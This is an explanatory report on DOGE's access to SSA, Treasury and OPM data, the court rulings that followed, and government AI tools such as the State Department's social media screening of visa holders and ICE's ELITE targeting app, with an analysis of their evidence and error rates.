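In April 2025 the SSA listed thousands of living immigrants as dead, which effectively cancelled Social Security numbers they had obtained legally, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Social Security Administration Agency Breakdown* (2026). The Associated Press put the number at more than 6,000. Employers, banks and benefit offices rely on the SSA's death records, so a living person listed in them may be unable to work legally or use a bank account. The White House publicly defended the move as a way to make people leave the country. Officials also said that those listed had criminal records or links to terrorism, but they did not publish the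 evidence.

In August 2025, Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE had made an unsecured cloud copy of NUMIDENT, the agency's master file of Social Security numbers, which covers more than 300 million people and includes their birth dates and parents' names. Frank on Fraud's *Social Security Administration Exec Whistleblower Quits After Alleging Security Breach* (2025) recounts that Borges resigned days later and called the resignation involuntary. His complaint, which remains an allegation, was that the data was exposed to a breach, and it did not document that one had happened. The SSA replied that the data sat in a long-established environment walled off from the internet. Even if Borges is right, DOGE copied one agency's database and did not merge it with another's.

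The most damaging facts came from the government. On 16 January 2026 its lawyers told the court in Maryland that some of the SSA's earlier sworn statements were wrong. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* and GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) summarise the admissions:

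- DOGE team members had shared data through a server run by Cloudflare, an outside company, without the SSA's approval.
- Two DOGE associates had received access to sensitive data after a judge's order of March 2025 prohibited it.
- One team member had signed an agreement to match SSA data to voter rolls for an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states.
- The SSA still did not know the full extent of DOGE's access and sharing.

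The government also said it had found no evidence that the team member gave the group any SSA data. The agreement alone does not prove a leak, but the government's statement offers little reassurance because the SSA doesn't know where its data went. The SSA referred the matter for investigation under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity.

Two further disclosures in 2026 are still allegations. In March, according to the technology blog Techdirt, the Washington Post reported a whistleblower's claim that a former DOGE engineer had left the SSA with databases on more than 500 million living and dead people and planned to use the data in a job at a government contractor. In June two Democratic senators asked a former member of the DOGE team about another whistleblower's claims, which they treat as serious, that the team had manipulated and falsified Social Security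 data (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026, *Letter to Jon Koval*).

More evidence may emerge from the Maryland lawsuit. In April 2026 Judge Ellen Hollander allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony about whether DOGE had disobeyed her orders. The government objected in its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), arguing that the case was moot because the SSA no longer had a DOGE team, and that the lawsuit was about the decision to grant access, not later misuse. Hollander rejected the motion on 26 June. In November American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued separately for the SSA's communications with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026).

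### Why the courts divided over DOGE's access

Unions, retirees' groups and states brought similar complaints in several courts and got very different results.

| Agency and court | What happened in 2025 | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, Maryland | Hollander blocked access in March and April; the Supreme Court suspended her injunction in June | Appeals court vacated the injunction in April 2026; the case continues |
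| Treasury, Education Department and Office of Personnel Management (OPM), Maryland | Judge Deborah Boardman blocked access in March; an appeals court suspended her order in April and overturned it in August | Appeals court refused a rehearing in spring 2026 |
| Treasury, New York | Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked access in February and lifted most limits by late May | Court dismissed the case in September 2026 |
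| Treasury, Washington | Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused an injunction in March | The government won in March 2026 |
| OPM, New York | Judge Denise Cote issued an injunction in June | Cote ruled the access unlawful in October 2026 |

Much of the disagreement is over whether it harms people when an unauthorized official can see their records, even if nobody misuses them. Hollander thought it did, and that no later judgment could undo the loss of privacy. Kollar-Kotelly wanted evidence of something worse, and in March 2025 she refused to restrict access to Treasury payment data because the plaintiffs had not shown that harm was imminent. She would have viewed the case differently if there had been a plan to publish the data or give it to people outside government with no duty of confidentiality.

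The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended Boardman's order. Judge Steven Agee objected that Boardman had required "nothing more than abstract access to personal information" to find an injury (quoted in The Jackpot's *Appeals Court Restores DOGE Access to Sensitive Information at US Agencies*). But on 30 April 2025 the full court left Hollander's limits on the SSA in place. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had broader access than nearly all SSA employees and had shown no need for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

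The Supreme Court intervened on 6 June with an unsigned order that let the DOGE team see SSA records "in order for those members to do their work", as quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court*. The order gave little explanation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the government had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The justices ruled without the corrections that the government filed seven months later.

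Lower-court judges then had to decide how much weight to give the Supreme Court's brief, temporary order. The Fourth Circuit cited it when it overturned Boardman's injunction in August 2025 (Sandiford, 2025, *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies*). In the SSA case, Judge Julius Richardson thought the Supreme Court's prediction controlled the outcome. Judge James Wynn replied that such interim orders "are not designed to announce governing law".

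The full Fourth Circuit vacated Hollander's injunction on 10 April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) describes how the judges split. Judge Toby Heytens wrote the main opinion, which only two colleagues joined in full. It held that the plaintiffs could sue because the disclosure was a real injury, similar to an invasion of privacy. It also held that they were not entitled to early relief, because damages or a permanent injunction might still repair the harm. Six judges wrote or joined an opinion that said there was no concrete injury, because general access to a vast database is unlike targeted snooping. Another six wanted to decide the appeal on the corrected record. King, who wrote for them, said the government had given the lower court "patently false information".

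Heytens called the January admissions "alarming" but left them for Hollander to consider. The government therefore won the appeal on the evidence as it stood in April 2025. The ruling removes the injunction without declaring DOGE's access lawful.

The facts at each agency differed too. The Treasury had hired the DOGE team members as its own employees, so Kollar-Kotelly treated the sharing as internal, according to *Victory for President Trump’s DOGE* by the ACLJ, a conservative legal group that had filed a brief supporting the government. She also held that the plaintiffs had not challenged a "final agency action", the threshold that the IRS–ICE agreement had just failed to meet at the D.C. Circuit, as Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reported. Kollar-Kotelly also blocked the IRS from sending addresses to ICE, so her rulings don't consistently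 favor or oppose the administration.

In New York, Vargas allowed DOGE staff to access the Treasury systems once the department had set up training, and the states did not object to access by properly trained staff, according to WHIO, an Ohio broadcaster. After DOGE dissolved, a judge dismissed the states' remaining claims about access as moot, Law360 reported in *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*.

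Cote, who sits in the same court, rejected that argument in the OPM case. OPM, the government's personnel office, has records on tens of millions of employees, retirees and job applicants. OPM said it had ended DOGE's access and tightened security. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* reported in March 2026 that Cote said OPM could reverse those policies if she dismissed the case.

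On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act both by disclosing records to DOGE and by failing to protect them (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped to bring the case, but the headline describes the ruling accurately. The government had argued that DOGE needed the data to modernise the workforce. Cote found no support for this in the record and noted that earlier modernisation projects had managed without such access. Unlike the injunctions, this is a decision on the merits, although the government can still appeal. Cote has yet to choose a remedy, and the plaintiffs want the court to make DOGE staff delete any copies they still have (Federal News Network, 2026, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*).

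## AI and automated tools inside the agencies

The SSA and OPM cases concerned records that people had given the government. In March 2025, the State Department turned to students' social media posts, which they had not submitted to it. Officials told Axios that the department's Catch and Revoke program would use AI to help check the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for terror groups such as Hamas. Del Valle relayed the Axios report in a short post.

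### From a post to a revoked visa

Del Valle noted that the officials also planned to have staff search internal databases for international students whom police had arrested at pro-Palestinian demonstrations since October 2023. This search needs no AI because it only checks whether a visa holder's details appear in an arrest record. Reviewing posts is harder because it requires interpreting what somebody meant.

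In the reported process, software reviews a student's social media account, officials consider what it flags, and the State Department revokes the visa. Revocation makes the student deportable under federal law, so DHS can start removal proceedings. Public descriptions of the programme do not include the model's name, its error rate or the time officials spend checking a flagged post. "AI-assisted" suggests that a person makes the final decision, but that person's review offers little protection if they approve hundreds of flags a day.

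The criteria are also vague, and a model's errors are hard to measure when nobody has defined a correct answer. In April 2025, EFF, the digital rights group that helped bring the OPM case, wrote that the reported criteria ranged from "pro-Hamas" sentiment to conduct showing a hostile attitude.

Even a very accurate model could flag mostly innocent people. Suppose it reviews 50,000 students' accounts, 100 of which support a terror group, and classifies 99% of accounts correctly. It would flag 99 of the 100, but also 499 of the other 49,900, so about five in six flagged students would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever software searches a large group for something rare.

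Some errors would come from misreading posts. If a student shared a Hamas statement to mock it, the software might miss the sarcasm, especially in Arabic or in a screenshot. Other errors would come from linking the wrong account to a student with a common name. A careful official could catch the first kind by reading the whole thread and the second by checking the username on the visa application.

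In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York quotes a cable of 25 March 2025 in which the State Department told consular officers that they could not revoke a visa on suspicion alone. They needed "particularized information" showing that the holder was ineligible under a specific provision. This is a formal safeguard, but the quoted limit applies to consular officers, and the statute separately lets the secretary of state revoke visas at his discretion.

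Rubio said in March 2025 that the State Department had revoked at least 300 visas, mostly those of students and visitors (Schneier, 2025, *The Trump Administration’s Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance*). He did not say how many of those cases began with AI, so the figure does not measure the software's effect.

Social media screening has since spread to more applicants. In June 2025 the State Department extended it to everyone applying for a student or exchange visa and told them to make their profiles public. The department added applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas that December. USCIS separately checks the social media of people seeking immigration benefits and reported 12,502 such checks in fiscal year 2025. A social media check may involve an official reading a profile without using AI.

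### The lawsuits over speech and surveillance

The case that has advanced furthest challenges the deportations themselves. Groups of university professors and Middle East scholars sued in Boston in March 2025. That September, after a two-week trial, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment through a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and faculty over pro-Palestinian protest. He set the policy aside in January 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. An appeals court suspended the part of his order that would have helped the groups' members quickly challenge changes in their immigration status. The government filed *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on 29 October, and the appeal does not yet have a hearing date.

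Rubio's legal defence relies on a 1952 immigration law that allows deportation when a person's presence could have serious foreign policy consequences (Washington Examiner, *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*). Judge Noël Wise in California found that standard too vague for students to follow. On 28 August 2026, she struck down parts of the deportation provisions in a case brought for Stanford's student newspaper. Noncitizen journalists there had quit, refused assignments or asked editors to remove articles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026).

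Neither ruling establishes that AI picked out the students. Citing Young's findings, the government says surveillance technology did not identify three green-card holders whose cases became prominent. The best known of them was Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the Columbia University protests, whose arrest Del Valle covered in an article headlined "The disappeared Columbia student is the start of a surveillance nightmare". If the government is right, Khalil's case is poor evidence of what the software can do, though it is still good evidence of retaliation for speech.

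A third lawsuit challenges the monitoring directly. The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students, filed it in New York with two other unions on 16 October 2025. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the State Department and DHS use AI to search for disfavoured opinions among noncitizens who are in the country lawfully. They want the court to stop the programme.

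The government replied that no such single programme exists. It said the unions had bundled public statements, media reports and a few enforcement actions by agencies that use different technologies for different purposes. It also argued that the unions had not shown a concrete injury, and that Congress requires people to contest deportation through the immigration courts. In 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a version of that last argument in Khalil's case.

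The unions' evidence of harm comes largely from surveys. Of the 257 noncitizens who answered the UAW's survey, 217 (84%) said they had changed what they did on social media because of the surveillance. Members who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, so 84% is not a reliable estimate for the whole membership, though 217 is still a lot of people.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go ahead on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions. He has not ruled that the government did what the unions allege, but they can now seek internal documents, which might reveal the models and their error rates.

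### Chatbots for office work

Most government AI is much more routine than this. In March 2025 Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, had given 1,500 of its staff a chatbot called GSAi. It ran on models from Anthropic and Meta, and they could use it to draft emails, summarise text or write code. The agency told staff not to enter nonpublic federal information.

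That ban matters more than the choice of model. As long as staff obey it, a chatbot has no access to personal records, so it may write a bad summary but can't match a taxpayer to the wrong address.

Lauren Feiner, not Del Valle, wrote The Verge's June 2025 story on the government's plan for a wider AI platform. That August the GSA launched USAi, which extended the GSAi idea to other agencies and let their staff try models from several companies.

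In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had warned managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor workers' communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. Its sources were unnamed people who knew of the warnings. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but that did not address whether DOGE was monitoring staff. The report is decent evidence that managers were warned, but weaker evidence that the software existed, since a rumour of surveillance could silence staff just as well.

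### ELITE and its confidence scores

Law enforcement is the main use of AI at DHS, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department's 2025 AI inventory includes Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which Palantir built for ICE. FedScoop reported that this was Palantir's first appearance in the inventory.

In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described how the tool works, using internal ICE material and an official's testimony. ELITE puts potential deportation targets on a map and lets officers open a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting, reports that the score runs from 0 to 100 and that officers can draw a shape on the map to select many people at once.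 It also reports that an ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas.

The score rates an address, not whether the person is deportable, dangerous or at home. A score of 80 means an 80% chance that the address is right only if someone has checked many addresses with that score and found the person at about 80% of them. Even then, about one in five of those addresses would be wrong. Without such a check, officers can use the score to rank leads but not to estimate how often they will go to the wrong home.

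The evidence on where the addresses come from is uneven:

| Possible source | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | The leaked user guide, according to 404 Media |
| Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes | 404 Media's reporting, which Fortune relayed |
| Rap sheets and warrants | DHS's own AI inventory |
| IRS | No public evidence that ELITE uses the 47,289 addresses |

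404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* supports the first row, and the guide also refers to other government agencies. Medicaid falls under HHS, so the first two rows may describe the same data. Palantir and DHS did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked how ICE uses the tool.

Much of ELITE may not be AI in any strong sense. Joining a health record to an immigration file is data matching, and a confidence score could come from simple rules, such as how recent an address is and how many agencies agree on it. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes a narrower use of generative AI, extracting addresses from rap sheets and warrants that are hard for officers to search. If the model copies an old address, or a relative's, the mistake could appear on the map like any other lead.

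DHS presumed that ELITE was "high-impact" and then decided that it was not. Under White House rules, that label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS could reasonably say that extracting an address only saves an officer some reading. The Oregon testimony makes this harder to accept, at least for the tool as a whole, because agents were using ELITE to choose where to go.

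Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* argues that relying on probability scores strains the rules on warrants and probable cause. For example, knowing a man's likely address gives agents no reason to believe that he is the next man to leave the building.

### Del Valle on surveillance and racial profiling

In February 2026, ICE agents on Staten Island repeatedly circled the same block looking for a 25-year-old Mexican man named Julio. They detained two Guatemalan men, aged 36 and 21, and said they believed each was their target. They then arrested a 47-year-old man because he had left the place they were watching.

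Del Valle retold the episode in her 29 May 2026 article on racial profiling. She argued that ICE has plenty of tools for tracking people down, but that they are "apparently far less effective than racial profiling". As evidence, she cited The City's investigation, *There Were 430 ICE Street Arrests in the New York Area* (Hogan, Adams and Chu, 2026). Federal data does not separate street arrests from others, so the reporters read more than 1,200 petitions in which detainees asked a court to release them.

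The petitions are strong evidence that appearance influenced many arrests. Latinos accounted for more than 93% of the street arrests but only 55% of arrests at places such as immigration courts and ICE check-ins. Both figures come from the same petitions, so differences in who files are unlikely to explain the gap. Agents also wrote in their reports that they had stopped men for resembling someone else. ICE says that its stops are legal and that people volunteer the information that leads to their arrest.

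The sample is limited because only about one detainee in ten filed a petition, and those who did had usually found a lawyer in time. Hogan and colleagues think the true number of street arrests is much higher. They are probably right, but the people who never filed may differ from those who did.

The claim about technology is much weaker than the claim about profiling. An arrest record shows whom agents took, and perhaps whom they wanted, but usually not what led them to the block. The same three men would be in custody whether a tool gave the agents an outdated address for Julio, the address was correct but he stayed indoors, or the agents used no tool at all.

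A fair test would also count successful searches. According to Latin Times, ICE data later analysed by The City recorded 811 of 3,191 arrests in New York City between August 2025 and 10 March 2026 as "collateral", meaning that the person was not the original target. About three-quarters were therefore not collateral, but this doesn't show that the software works, because ICE can find people who turn up for appointments without it.

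Whether profiling is more effective than careful tracking also depends on what "effective" means. Stopping men who look Latino may produce more arrests, but it did not find Julio. If ICE mainly wants high numbers, Del Valle may well be right that profiling serves it better. But ICE could also combine the two, using ELITE to direct agents to a neighbourhood with many potential targets, where they then choose people by appearance. The technology would then be partly responsible for the lopsided arrest figures, so they would not be evidence that it had failed.

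Settling the matter would require linking ELITE's leads to the arrests that followed and counting how often agents found the person they were looking for. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records on its use of Palantir's tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.
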